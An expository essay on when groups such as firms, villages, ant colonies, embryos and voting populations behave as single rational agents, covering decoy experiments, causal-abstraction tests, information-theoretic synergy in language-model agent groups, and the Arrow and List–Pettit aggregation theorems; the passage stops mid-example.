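# How firms, societies and organisms come to act as rational wholes

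## Members, groups and what it means for a group to be rational

A firm, a parliament, an ant colony and an animal's body all consist of smaller parts that act on their own, yet people routinely describe each of them as one decision-maker. A newspaper reports that a company has decided to leave a market, and a naturalist asks why a colony chose one nest over another. People have long compared societies to living bodies. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, finds the comparison in Plato, Hobbes and the sociologist Herbert Spencer. It also gave biology the word "superorganism". Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, recount that William Morton Wheeler used the word in 1911 for insect colonies with one caste that breeds and another that works. Economists, political theorists and biologists now study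 much the same question, mostly in different terms, of how parts that know little and have their own interests can produce coherent choices.

A member is any part of a group that can act, such as a cell, an insect, an employee or a voter. A subagent is a member that pursues its own objective and is viewed as part of a larger agent. A group agent is a group whose joint behaviour an observer can predict well by treating the group as one agent with one objective. Many groups, such as a crowd leaving a stadium, are not group agents.

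### Four groups

In a firm that builds bicycles, the sales staff know what the shops are asking for, the welders know which frames crack, and the accountants know how much cash is left. The owners want profit. The staff want that too, up to a point, and they also want higher pay and to get home on time.

No one owns or runs a village that shares an irrigation canal. Farmers near the intake get water first, and those at the far end get what remains. The channel silts up every year and somebody has to dig it out, but the water flows just as well to the fields of farmers who didn't help.

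An ant colony that needs a new nest must settle on a single site, but no ant directs the search, not even the queen. The queen of a social insect colony lays eggs and doesn't give orders, as Seeley (2002) points out in *When Is Self-Organization Used in Biological Systems?*

Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, treat a multicellular animal as a group of cells, though few people think of a newt that way. Normally, about eight cells signal to one another to build a newt's kidney tubule at the right diameter. In experiments from the 1940s that they describe, embryos with oversized cells built a tubule of the same diameter from fewer cells. When the cells were very large, a single cell formed the tubule by bending around itself, which newt cells don't usually do.

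It isn't always obvious where a member stops and a group begins. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Philosophy of Biology*, gives the example of quaking aspen, where hundreds or thousands of seemingly separate trees grow from one connected root system. Counting trunks gives a very different number from counting genetic individuals, though both counts are correct.

### Objectives and expected utility

An objective is a standard that ranks outcomes from worse to better, usually by giving each a number. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen describe this idea using a tool from economics with three parts: the strategy an agent uses, the set of all strategies open to it, and a function that scores each strategy. A strategy is optimal if no other in the set scores higher. The function defines a goal but doesn't imply that the agent reaches it, so a badly run firm can still have profit as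 its objective, and a poorly adapted colony can still have reproduction.

Most choices have uncertain results, and the standard way to score them is by expected utility. Utility is the number that the objective gives to an outcome. To get the expected utility of a strategy, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability under that strategy and add up the products:

EU(strategy) = Σ P(outcome | strategy) × U(outcome)

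Suppose the bicycle firm can either launch an electric model, with a 30% chance of gaining 100 and a 70% chance of losing 20, or make a safe upgrade to the old model worth 10. If utility is money, the launch has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16, which beats the upgrade. But if a loss of 20 would alarm the bank, and the owners count it as −40, this change in objective lowers the launch's expected utility to 2, so the upgrade is better even though the odds are the same.

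Biologists use the same sum for organisms that have no concept of probability. Gardner and Grafen compute a group's expected reproductive success by weighting its success in each possible future by the chance of that future. They concede that the choice of this objective is largely arbitrary. Watson and Levin describe the cells of the same kind of animal as pursuing a target anatomy. Both descriptions may be useful, but they use different objectives, so a group can be called effective only relative to a stated objective.

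### Consistency, accuracy and effectiveness

People who call a group rational may mean that it is consistent, accurate or effective. A group is consistent if its choices and judgments don't contradict one another. If a committee picks A over B, B over C, and then C over A, no objective can describe its choices, because A can't score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A group is accurate if the beliefs it acts on match the facts. It is effective if it achieves much of what it could with the means it has, judged by its own objective. These qualities often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

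A group's decisions can be consistent with one another and still rest on a false belief. Suppose the bicycle firm's board adopts a single forecast that sales will double. Purchasing orders steel, production hires and finance borrows to match it, and no department's decision conflicts with any other's. Then sales fall by a tenth, and the firm goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsold frames.

Every farmer in the village can see the silt and correctly predicts that it will block the channel in early July. The village meeting votes unanimously to clear the channel, but nobody turns up on the appointed morning, and the crop fails. The group's accurate beliefs do little good because its conduct contradicts its vote.

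The third case comes from locusts. Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023), in *All intelligence is collective intelligence*, cite evidence that cannibalism may drive the movement of some migrating swarms: insects pursue and flee one another, the whole mass ends up moving together, and this can carry it to better feeding grounds. No locust needs a belief about where the food is, and the members' actions are about as far from a common plan as one could imagine. Still, the swarm gets there. (It is effective by the objective of reaching food. By the objective of keeping every locust alive it does rather badly.)

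### What members know and what members want

Every group faces an information problem, because its members know different things, and an interest problem, because they want different things. Much of the confusion about collective behaviour comes from treating the two as one. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between coordination and cooperation. The paper's coordination problems include timing, the resources needed to send messages and limits on how much a message can carry. Its cooperation problems include conflicting preferences and free-riding, which means enjoying a group's benefits while holding back one's own contribution.

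Lack of information can make a group fail even when its members' interests don't conflict. Seeley, drawing on Friedrich Hayek and Herbert Simon, explains that a centre can run a large system only if it can gather the information scattered among all the members, combine it into a decision and send instructions back out. Ant colonies can't do this. When a colony moves to a new nest, some workers carry brood out of the old one while others carry it back in. Seeley also retells a report of army ants in Guyana that followed one another around a circle about 100 metres across for two days, gradually dying of exhaustion. The ants weren't cheating one another, but each was responding to the ant in front and had no way to learn that the column had formed a circle. Seeley's human example is IBM, which decentralized in the 1980s and found its divisions duplicating one another's work at great cost, though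 I'm less confident that the divisions all wanted the same thing.

The interest problem can do the same damage even when everybody knows everything. In a simple example, four farmers each have 10 units of money or days of labour, which they can keep or put into a canal. Every unit put in yields 1.6 units of extra harvest, and the canal waters all four fields equally, so each farmer gets a quarter of the yield whether or not he contributed. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Each farmer ends up with what he kept plus 0.4 for every unit that anyone put in.

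| Farmers who contribute all 10 | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Village total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

Each farmer ends up with 16 if all contribute and 10 if none do. If only one holds back, he gets 22 and the other three get 12 each. For each unit a farmer contributes, he gets back only 0.4, so he loses 0.6 whatever the others do, while the village as a whole gains 0.6. This conflict arises whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 but less than the number of members, here 4. If it were above 4, even a perfectly selfish farmer would help clear the canal, and if it were below 1, the canal wouldn't be worth clearing.

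So four farmers who each maximize their own expected utility finish with 40 between them when they could have had 64. This result assumes that they care only about their own harvest, but many real people care about more than that. *An Evolutionary Theory of the Firm* assumes that both self-interest and moral sentiments drive human behaviour.

If the farmers instead cared only about the village total but wrongly believed that each unit put into the canal yields 0.9, they would sensibly keep their money, and everyone would again end with 10. An outsider who saw only the harvest couldn't tell the two villages apart, but they need different remedies. Showing the devoted farmers the true figure would quickly fix their problem. The selfish farmers already know the true figure, so they need a change in what each stands to gain, such as a fine of more than 6 for not contributing.

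Some groups in nature have high cooperation or low conflict, but not both. The biologist Queller, in a conference talk on multicellularity, distinguishes these two properties and places human societies among groups with a great deal of both cooperation and conflict. The members of an aphid clone have almost nothing to fight over, but they also do little together. A group without conflict may still lack a division of labour or a way to share what its members know.

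Sometimes a single arrangement deals with both problems. Pilgrim and colleagues observe that a homing pigeon flying with a flock can't free-ride completely on the others' navigation, because by flying along it adds its own sense of direction to the flock's. More often, the interest problem makes the information problem worse. For example, the farmer at the far end of the canal knows best how dry his field is, but also has the most reason to exaggerate.

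### Whether every individual is a collective

Watson and Levin think the line between individuals and groups can't be defended. They argue that all individuals are collectives made of parts that used to be individuals themselves: the ancestors of an animal's cells lived alone, some structures inside those cells descend from free-living bacteria, and the first chromosomes joined molecules that had once copied themselves separately. Even a brain, the usual model of a single intelligence, consists of neurons that are individually unintelligent. On this view, how the parts connect is what matters, and a collective looks like a single individual when its parts coordinate well.

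Watson and Levin's best evidence is how embryos cope with disruption. Tadpoles can develop normal faces from scrambled starting positions, even though no single cell can determine how many eyes there should be or where they belong. This is good evidence that a group can itself solve problems, but weaker evidence for their larger conjecture that the same relationships make something a unit of evolution and let it integrate information and act as a self. They offer that conjecture as a hypothesis for future work.

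Falandays and colleagues reach a similar position by elimination. They examine insect colonies, bodies, brains, small human groups and cultures, find that intelligence comes from collective interaction in each case, and ask what, if anything, the term "individual intelligence" still refers to. They place systems on a continuum according to how much their parts rely on one another. To the objection that cells in a body are close kin, they reply that some wasps and bees live in colonies without high relatedness, and that unrelated slime mould cells can gather into something that looks like a multicellular organism.

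The opposing view is that an organism differs in kind from a firm because its cells are clones that natural selection keeps or discards together. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* holds that conflict was absent at the origin of multicellularity because the cells' evolutionary interests coincided completely. Gardner and Grafen find full formal support for treating a group as a fitness-maximizing agent when its members are clones, partial support when something represses competition among them, and none when genetically different members are free to compete. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that a thing's traits can be explained by its goals only if it has "unity of purpose", and he thinks organisms meet this condition far more readily than groups do.

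Ant colonies don't fit clearly into either camp. Their members usually aren't clones, and Twyman and Gardner have extended the formal case to colonies in which only the queen reproduces. But kinship still seems to have mattered when such colonies first evolved. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that insect colonies with permanently sterile workers evolved only where a single female founded the colony after mating with a single male. This weakens the reply from Falandays and colleagues, but it doesn't restore the rule that members must be identical.

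Human groups are less clearly individuals. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, proposes that human society is becoming a higher-level individual, and points to the growth of the largest political unit from hundreds of people to more than a billion, and of distinct occupations from a handful to thousands. Hardly anyone could now survive outside society. Nejad Kourki accepts that people depend on society in this way but denies that it is becoming a higher-level individual, because societies don't typically reproduce as units in a population of competing societies. The same doubt applies to firms, and employees, unlike liver cells, can also leave to join a competitor.

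Both sides can be right, because they study different parts of the problem. The embryo experiments show cells solving an information problem, while the arguments about clones concern interests. A newt's cells start with almost entirely aligned interests, but they still have to determine, without a supervisor, how wide a tubule should be. The bicycle firm has to solve the same sort of problem with people who would each sometimes rather not be at work.

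## How to tell whether a group behaves as one agent

An observer can check if a firm or a colony behaves like an individual, whether or not biologists would count it as one. Researchers have looked for contradictions in a group's choices, tried to predict its behaviour from a single objective, and tested whether its members' actions together carry information that none carries alone. These checks can give different results because they measure different things.

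### Choices that a third option shouldn't change

Suppose the bicycle firm is choosing between two suppliers of steel tubing. Supplier A is cheap but slow, supplier B is fast but expensive, and the firm's buyer thinks they are about equally good. Then supplier C offers tubing that arrives as fast as B's but at an even higher price. No one should order from C, and nothing about A or B has changed. Yet people facing such choices tend to move towards B, which looks like a bargain next to C. Psychologists call C a decoy and the shift a decoy effect. The shift is inconsistent because if an objective gives A and B fixed scores, adding C can't change which score is higher. Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, therefore consider a decision-maker rational if it assesses each option by its own value and not by comparison with the other options.

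Experimenters tried the decoy on *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, a tiny ant from eastern North America. A colony of 50 to 200 can live inside one nutshell. When something destroys the nest, scouts look for a new one, and the colony moves once enough of them (a quorum) have gathered at the same site. According to Animalwise's *The Rational Ant* (2011), the experimenters built nests by cutting cavities in balsa wood, covering them with glass slides and drilling entrances, and they used plastic filters to control the light. Nest A was dark, which ants like, but had a large entrance that would be hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but a bright interior. When offered only these two, about half of the 26 colonies chose each nest.

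The experimenters then added a decoy, for example a nest with B's small entrance and an even brighter interior. A few colonies moved into the decoy itself, while the rest still divided evenly between A and B, according to a news report that Animalwise quotes. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* is therefore a little too generous in saying that the decoys had no effect and that the colonies "always made rational decisions". The sample is also small. If 26 colonies each chose once by tossing a coin, a split at least as lopsided as 17 to 9 would occur about one time in six, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest decoy effect.

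Comparing ants directly with colonies makes the result more convincing. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave the same difficult choice between two nests to whole colonies and to single ants separated from their colonies. The lone ants switched their preference depending on which unattractive decoy they had encountered, while the colonies kept the same preference with or without a decoy.

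Averaging alone can't explain why colonies resist a decoy that sways individual ants. Pooling opinions cancels errors that point in different directions, but it strengthens an error that every ant shares. Suppose a decoy makes each of 101 ants 60% likely to favour nest B when it ought to be indifferent. If the ants voted independently, B would win about 98% of the time. So the colonies can't just be counting the opinions of ants that have each inspected every nest.

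Pratt's explanation is that an ant in a colony usually knows only one site, so it has no other site to compare it with. The ant judges whether that site is good enough, and recruits nestmates more readily to better sites. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) models a related species, *Temnothorax albipennis*, with scouts that recruit to any site above a quality threshold and otherwise keep searching. The models reproduced the colonies' choices without any scout comparing two nests. But the ants may use a different rule that leads to the same choices.

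Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, found a way to check this by timing ants' decisions. A decision-maker that compares two options has to wait until one is ahead by some margin, so a second option should slow it down. If separate scouts assess the options in parallel, the colony settles on whichever is accepted first, so a second option can shorten the decision but not lengthen it. Suppose two equally good nests each independently take a colony either 60 or 100 minutes to settle on, with equal odds. With one nest available, the decision takes 80 minutes on average. With both, it takes 100 minutes only when both nests are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 70 minutes without any ant working faster.

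Lone ants took longer with two nests than with one, as the comparison model predicts. Colonies were faster with two, as the race model predicts. Both differences had a p-value of 0.04, which means that a gap at least that large would arise 4 times in 100 if the number of nests made no difference. The race model also predicts that colonies will be unusually quick when they pick the worse of two nests, because a bad nest can win only when it gets off to a fast start. Colonies showed this pattern (p = 0.01) and lone ants didn't. The model predicts a slight speed-up for colonies that picked the better nest, but the experiment found no significant one.

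The timing experiment supports Pratt's explanation indirectly. It didn't test the decoy effect itself, because its nests differed only in entrance size and a decoy effect requires a trade-off between at least two qualities. It does suggest that ants can compare nests, since a lone ant with no memory of earlier visits should have settled sooner when there were two nests, and the real ants took longer. Individual scouts can compare nests only poorly, but the colony is consistent because it spreads the work so that most of them never need to.

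Lone workers are also a slightly unfair benchmark, because a worker rarely chooses a home by itself in nature and evolution hasn't shaped it to do well alone. Even so, colonies were no more accurate when one nest was plainly better than the other. They chose the worse nest in about 18% of cases, and lone ants did so in about 16%. Colonies do seem to use their time more sensibly. If two nests are nearly the same, a wrong choice does little harm, so the choice should be quick. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* reports that people take longer when the options are close, and that ant colonies avoid this error.

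Human groups can't rely on their members' ignorance in this way, because people around a table usually hear about all the options. They still tend to make fewer mistakes of logic than people on their own. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews economic experiments and finds that groups generally come closer than individuals to the calculating agent of economic theory. For example, many people who read a description of a politically active woman judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Pairs and trios make this mistake less often. The review also finds that groups often trust and cooperate less than individuals in games where trust or cooperation would leave everyone better off. Similarly, a household that discusses the canal at dinner may be quicker to see that it gains by staying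 at home.

### Predicting a group from a single objective

A colony that passes the decoy test has avoided one kind of contradiction in one kind of choice. A stronger test would be whether a single objective predicts what a group does across many circumstances, including new ones. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) set out such a test for group agents, which they call collective agents.

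Their tool is causal abstraction, a way of checking whether a simple model of a system can stand in for a detailed one. A detailed model of the bicycle firm would include every employee. A simple model might have one decision-maker, "the firm", which sets a price to maximize profit. A translation between the two models turns everything the employees do into one price. It also turns a change in the detailed model, such as a new sales bonus, into a change in the simple one, such as the firm giving more weight to the number of bicycles sold.

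An observer can now get to a price in two ways. One is to introduce the bonus in the detailed model, let all the employees respond, and translate the result. The other is to translate the bonus first and let the simple firm respond to it. The simple model is a valid abstraction if the two answers agree for every change that the translation covers:

translation(detailed outcome after the change) = simple outcome after translation(the change)

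The test is demanding because a model must predict how the firm responds to changes. Many models could fit the firm's past prices, but one with the wrong objective will probably mispredict its prices after somebody alters the bonus.

Any group can be described as a rational agent if the observer is free to choose its utility function. If a firm's utility is said to be 7 whatever happens, then every price it could set is optimal, and so is going bankrupt. This claim can never be wrong because it rules nothing out, and the same reasoning would make a stone a perfect maximizer. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for something that follows a different rule of behaviour in at least two different settings. A thermostat reacts to its surroundings by turning on the heating when a room gets cold, but it would follow the same rule if an electrician had wired the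 heater to blow cold air, so it doesn't qualify.

They also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if no member would ever change its own rule, provided that the simple model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. So if scout ants really follow fixed thresholds, their colony may not qualify as an agent during a single move to a new nest, however sensible its choice looks. Natural selection can change the thresholds, but only over generations.

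#### An actor and a critic

The clearest example in the paper is a kind of learning program made up of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is to get the highest prediction from the critic, and the critic's objective is to make its predictions match the real reward. So neither part aims to maximize the real reward, although the program as a whole seems to.

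Suppose the actor can choose between two advertisements that earn 8 and 5. An accurate critic predicts 8 and 5, and the actor picks the first. If the first advertisement's earnings later fall to 3, the critic lowers its prediction and the actor switches to the second. Someone who watched only the actions and rewards would see a single agent seeking reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this description is a valid abstraction of the two-part system.

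The proof resolves a puzzle about incentives. The program's rewards depend on the state of the world, so it appears to have an incentive to influence that state. An established method for identifying incentives from diagrams of single agents finds no such incentive in either the actor or the critic. The incentive appears when the two are modelled as one agent, but it depends on the critic continuing to learn. If the critic stopped learning, the actor would keep running the stale advertisement, and the single-agent model would give wrong predictions.

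#### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues then applied the test to voters in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility depends on her own country's pollution q and the world total Q:

U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

Each citizen gains from her country's pollution at first, perhaps through cheaper goods, but the gain tails off and then reverses. She also suffers from the world's total pollution. The numbers a, b and d differ from person to person. The experimenters repeatedly lowered citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the resulting equilibrium, a set of votes in which no citizen could do better by changing only her own vote.

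The simple model replaces each country's citizens with one agent whose utility has the same form, with coefficients A, B and D. Given what the other countries do, this agent's best level of pollution, q, is where its utility stops rising, at A − 2Bq − 2DQ = 0, or q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q. A country therefore pollutes less when the world total, Q, is higher. A neural network learned to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in each country's A/B. Whether this worked depended heavily on the country's aggregation rule, the procedure for turning its citizens' votes into one decision.

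Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, each voter reports how much each outcome is worth to her. The outcome with the highest total wins, and each voter pays for the loss her vote causes the others. Suppose Ann would gain 5 from a new factory, while Bea would lose 3 and Carl would lose 1. The factory goes ahead, and Ann pays 4. Bea could block it by claiming a loss of 6, but that would deprive Ann and Carl of a net gain of 4, so she would have to pay 4 to avoid a loss of 3. The rule is incentive-compatible, meaning that each voter does best by reporting honestly.

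Under median voting, each citizen names a level of pollution and the country adopts the median. Under the random-dictator rule, the country picks one citizen at random and adopts the level she prefers.

The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay where it was before anyone's preferences changed or, for the random dictator, at its average level. The errors below are totals for the five countries.

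| Voting rule | Error of the country-as-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result follows almost entirely from the algebra. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule maximizes the sum of the citizens' utilities, and if every citizen's utility has the form a·q − b·q² − d·Q², the sum has that form too. The country is therefore an agent of the assumed kind, and its A is the total of its citizens' a's. The small remaining error presumably comes from the neural network.

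A country that uses median voting behaves like its middle citizen, but a tax can change who that citizen is, which is probably why the model does slightly worse. The median rule also works better here because each citizen has one best level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. When preferences are less orderly than this, majority votes can contradict each other, a problem that the impossibility theorems on voting make precise.

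Under the random-dictator rule, the model predicted less accurately than a baseline that assumed nothing had changed. Some of this is due to the randomness of the draw, since even the baseline's error was almost four times as large as under the other rules. A country's average choice over many draws might be easier to predict. But although each dictator has a coherent objective, the country as a whole doesn't act on a stable one. The same 1,000 people can therefore be close to a single agent under one voting rule and not under another.

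The simulation is a proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues put simplicity ahead of realism. Their model started with the correct form of the utility function, which no one would know for a real country. A failed prediction may therefore mean that the group isn't an agent, or just that the observer assumed the wrong form of utility function.

### Whether the whole carries information that its members don't

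Researchers can look for signs of an integrated group without guessing its objective. Riedl (2025) tried this with groups of AI agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each agent was a language model, a program that produces text in response to written instructions. The main experiments used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

In each round of a guessing game, every agent names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents then learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many of them there are. Suppose ten agents have to reach 143. If they all say 15, the total is 150, and if they all say 14, it is 140. Agents that reason alike can swing between the two forever, because ten identical whole numbers never add up to 143. To reach 143, some agents have to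 say 14 while others say 15. Human groups do this by settling into complementary roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of ten under each of three sets of instructions. Some groups got only the rules. In others, each agent also got a persona with a name, occupation, personality traits and values. The rest got personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

The analysis splits up the information that members carry about some target, such as the group's next error. "Information" here means how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, write it like this for two members:

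total information = redundant + unique to member 1 + unique to member 2 + synergistic

Information is redundant when an observer can get it from either of two members alone, like the time from two accurate watches, and synergistic when the observer needs both. If two agents each pick an odd or even number at random, an observer who sees one number learns nothing about whether the sum is odd, but an observer who sees both knows. Redundancy makes a group robust because it can lose a member and still have the information. Synergy lets members contribute different things, but losing one member can destroy the information they provide together.

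One test in Riedl checks whether a group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate predictions are added up. To pass, a group must score higher than the same calculation gives on scrambled records, which contain no real coordination. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed individually at p < 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups, which gives a result very unlikely to be due to chance, and from a bias-corrected version of the measure, which is typically above zero under all three sets of instructions. This synergy is therefore a faint regularity across hundreds of groups, and an engineer couldn't use the test to confirm it in a particular group.

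The instructions had a clearer effect on how the groups coordinated. Personas made agents differ from one another in stable ways; for example, some consistently guessed lower. The guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably predicted the group's next error only when agents were also told to think about the others. Even then, a trio predicted it no better than its best pair, so the coordination wasn't very intricate.

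We can be less certain that any of this helped the groups win. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, though groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). That fits the idea that members need to work toward the same goal and contribute different things. But although the agents who thought about one another formed a more integrated group, the overall success rate didn't differ significantly between the three sets of instructions.

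Riedl found similar patterns in several other capable models, while a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept swinging between high and low. All of these results come from one game that practically requires synergy. The measure also depends partly on which definition of redundancy the analyst chooses. Riedl and Rosas point out that the equation for two members leaves one quantity undetermined without such a definition, and that some of the reasonable requirements for a definition are incompatible.

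### Groups that do well at many things

Researchers who study human teams have mostly looked at performance instead. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave a variety of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single score for each group accounted for much of this pattern, as general intelligence does for individuals. A group's score wasn't strongly related to the average or highest intelligence of its members. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading other people's feelings and took more equal turns in conversation, and in groups with more women.

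Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The structure of group task performance*, reanalysed the evidence and thought it weak. One of their objections is that a few groups making little effort could produce a common factor. Suppose 5 groups out of 50 are bored and hardly try at anything. They will score badly on every task, and this alone will make scores on different tasks correlate, even if ability in the other 45 groups is unrelated from one task to the next. The resulting common factor would reflect boredom rather than ability.

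Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, responded with far more data, from 22 studies of 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. They again found a common factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' individual skill did. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of its samples. But the team included some of the researchers who first proposed the factor, which makes the study weaker as independent confirmation, and more data alone won't remove a problem like the bored groups.

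The collective intelligence factor, whatever its exact size, measures effectiveness, and a group can score well on it while reaching its answers inconsistently. The decoy experiments measure only consistency. A colony that always moved into the brightest nest with the widest entrance would pass them, even though that choice might keep it from surviving the winter. The prediction test in Jørgensen and colleagues also measures consistency, but more strictly, because one objective has to account for how the group responds to change. It would work just as well for a country whose citizens were all wrong about the harm that pollution does. An experimenter has to know the right answer to measure accuracy, as in the test where about 82% of the colonies chose the plainly better nest. Synergy and redundancy measure how far the members' actions depend on one another, which is different from all three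 qualities, so the cannibal locusts might score rather well on them.

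## Combining votes and judgments without contradiction

A group can contradict itself even when none of its members does. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
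| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent. But if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it and that he isn't liable. This happens because a different pair of judges supports each premise, and only Judge 3 belongs to both pairs. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts, and lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls it the discursive dilemma, because any group that votes on connected questions can face it.

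### Arrow's theorem

Votes on what to do can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose three partners in the bicycle firm rank three plans. The first partner's order is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the partners vote on two plans first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes can choose the result.

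The problem needs at least three options. With only two, majority voting is the one procedure that satisfies a short list of attractive conditions, which Kenneth May proved in 1952 and List and Pettit recount in a companion paper. Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student in economics, asked whether any aggregation rule could do as well with more options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), the modern version of his result uses five conditions:

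- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings. Three people ranking three options, with ties allowed, can produce 2,197 combinations.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
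- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options.

The usual proof shows that power has to shrink to one person. A set of members is decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever all of them do. By weak Pareto, the full membership is decisive. If the first two partners are also decisive, the firm must rank B above C, because both of them do. If the firm also ranks A above C, it sides with the first partner against the other two. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A, and since B is above C, B must be above A, which only the second partner thinks. Either way, one partner has prevailed alone, and the same argument splits any decisive set with more than one member.

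A partner who prevails alone on one pair of options will prevail on all of them. Suppose the second partner gets B ranked above A against everyone else's wishes. By independence, she will do so whenever the partners divide that way on A and B. Now suppose she ranks B first, A second and C third, while the others put A first and rank B and C however they like. The firm ranks B above A because of her and A above C because everyone does, so it must rank B above C. The others' opinions about B and C made no difference, so she alone decides that pair too. Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that she is a dictator.

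Some political theorists, following William Riker, conclude that government by the will of the people is incoherent. A milder reading is that Arrow asked for a lot from very little information. A ranking doesn't show whether someone slightly prefers A to B or would be ruined by B. Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because he thought one person's utility couldn't meaningfully be added to another's. Harsanyi's theorem depends on such sums.

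### List and Pettit's theorem

The corresponding theorem concerns aggregation rules for yes-or-no judgments. List and Pettit require the group's judgments to be complete, consistent and deductively closed. Complete means that the group accepts each proposition or its negation, consistent means that it never accepts both, and deductively closed means that it accepts whatever follows from the propositions it has already accepted, provided that this is among the questions before it. They then set three conditions for the rule:

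- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments with one another.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition.

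No rule can do all this for a group of two or more members if the questions include two separate propositions, their conjunction ("both are true") and its negation ("they aren't both true").

The three judges show why. Anonymity and systematicity imply that the court's verdict on a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two that there was a breach, and two that there was not both a contract and a breach, so the court must accept all three propositions or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both", because it has rejected "not both". But "both" implies that there was a contract, which the court has also rejected.

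Adding judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. An odd-numbered court can still have it if each extra pair of judges consists of one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. On an even-numbered court, "both" and "not both" can have equal support, so the court would have to accept these two contradictory claims or accept neither.

Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt, and List and Pettit concede that it is demanding. The law treats contract and breach as reasons for a verdict, so a court has some justification for handling them differently from the verdict itself. Later theorems still establish impossibility results with weaker conditions in place of systematicity.

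### The ways out and what they cost

Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote only on contract and breach, and the majority views on those two questions determine the verdict. The court finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think he isn't. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on liability, and the court finds him not liable. The court then can't give the majority's view on both premises as its reasons, and the vote doesn't determine which one to reject. As Kornhauser and Sager (2004) put it, a group in this position can vote coherently on its reasons or on its outcomes, but not on both.

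The premise-based procedure can even overrule every voter. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
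|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

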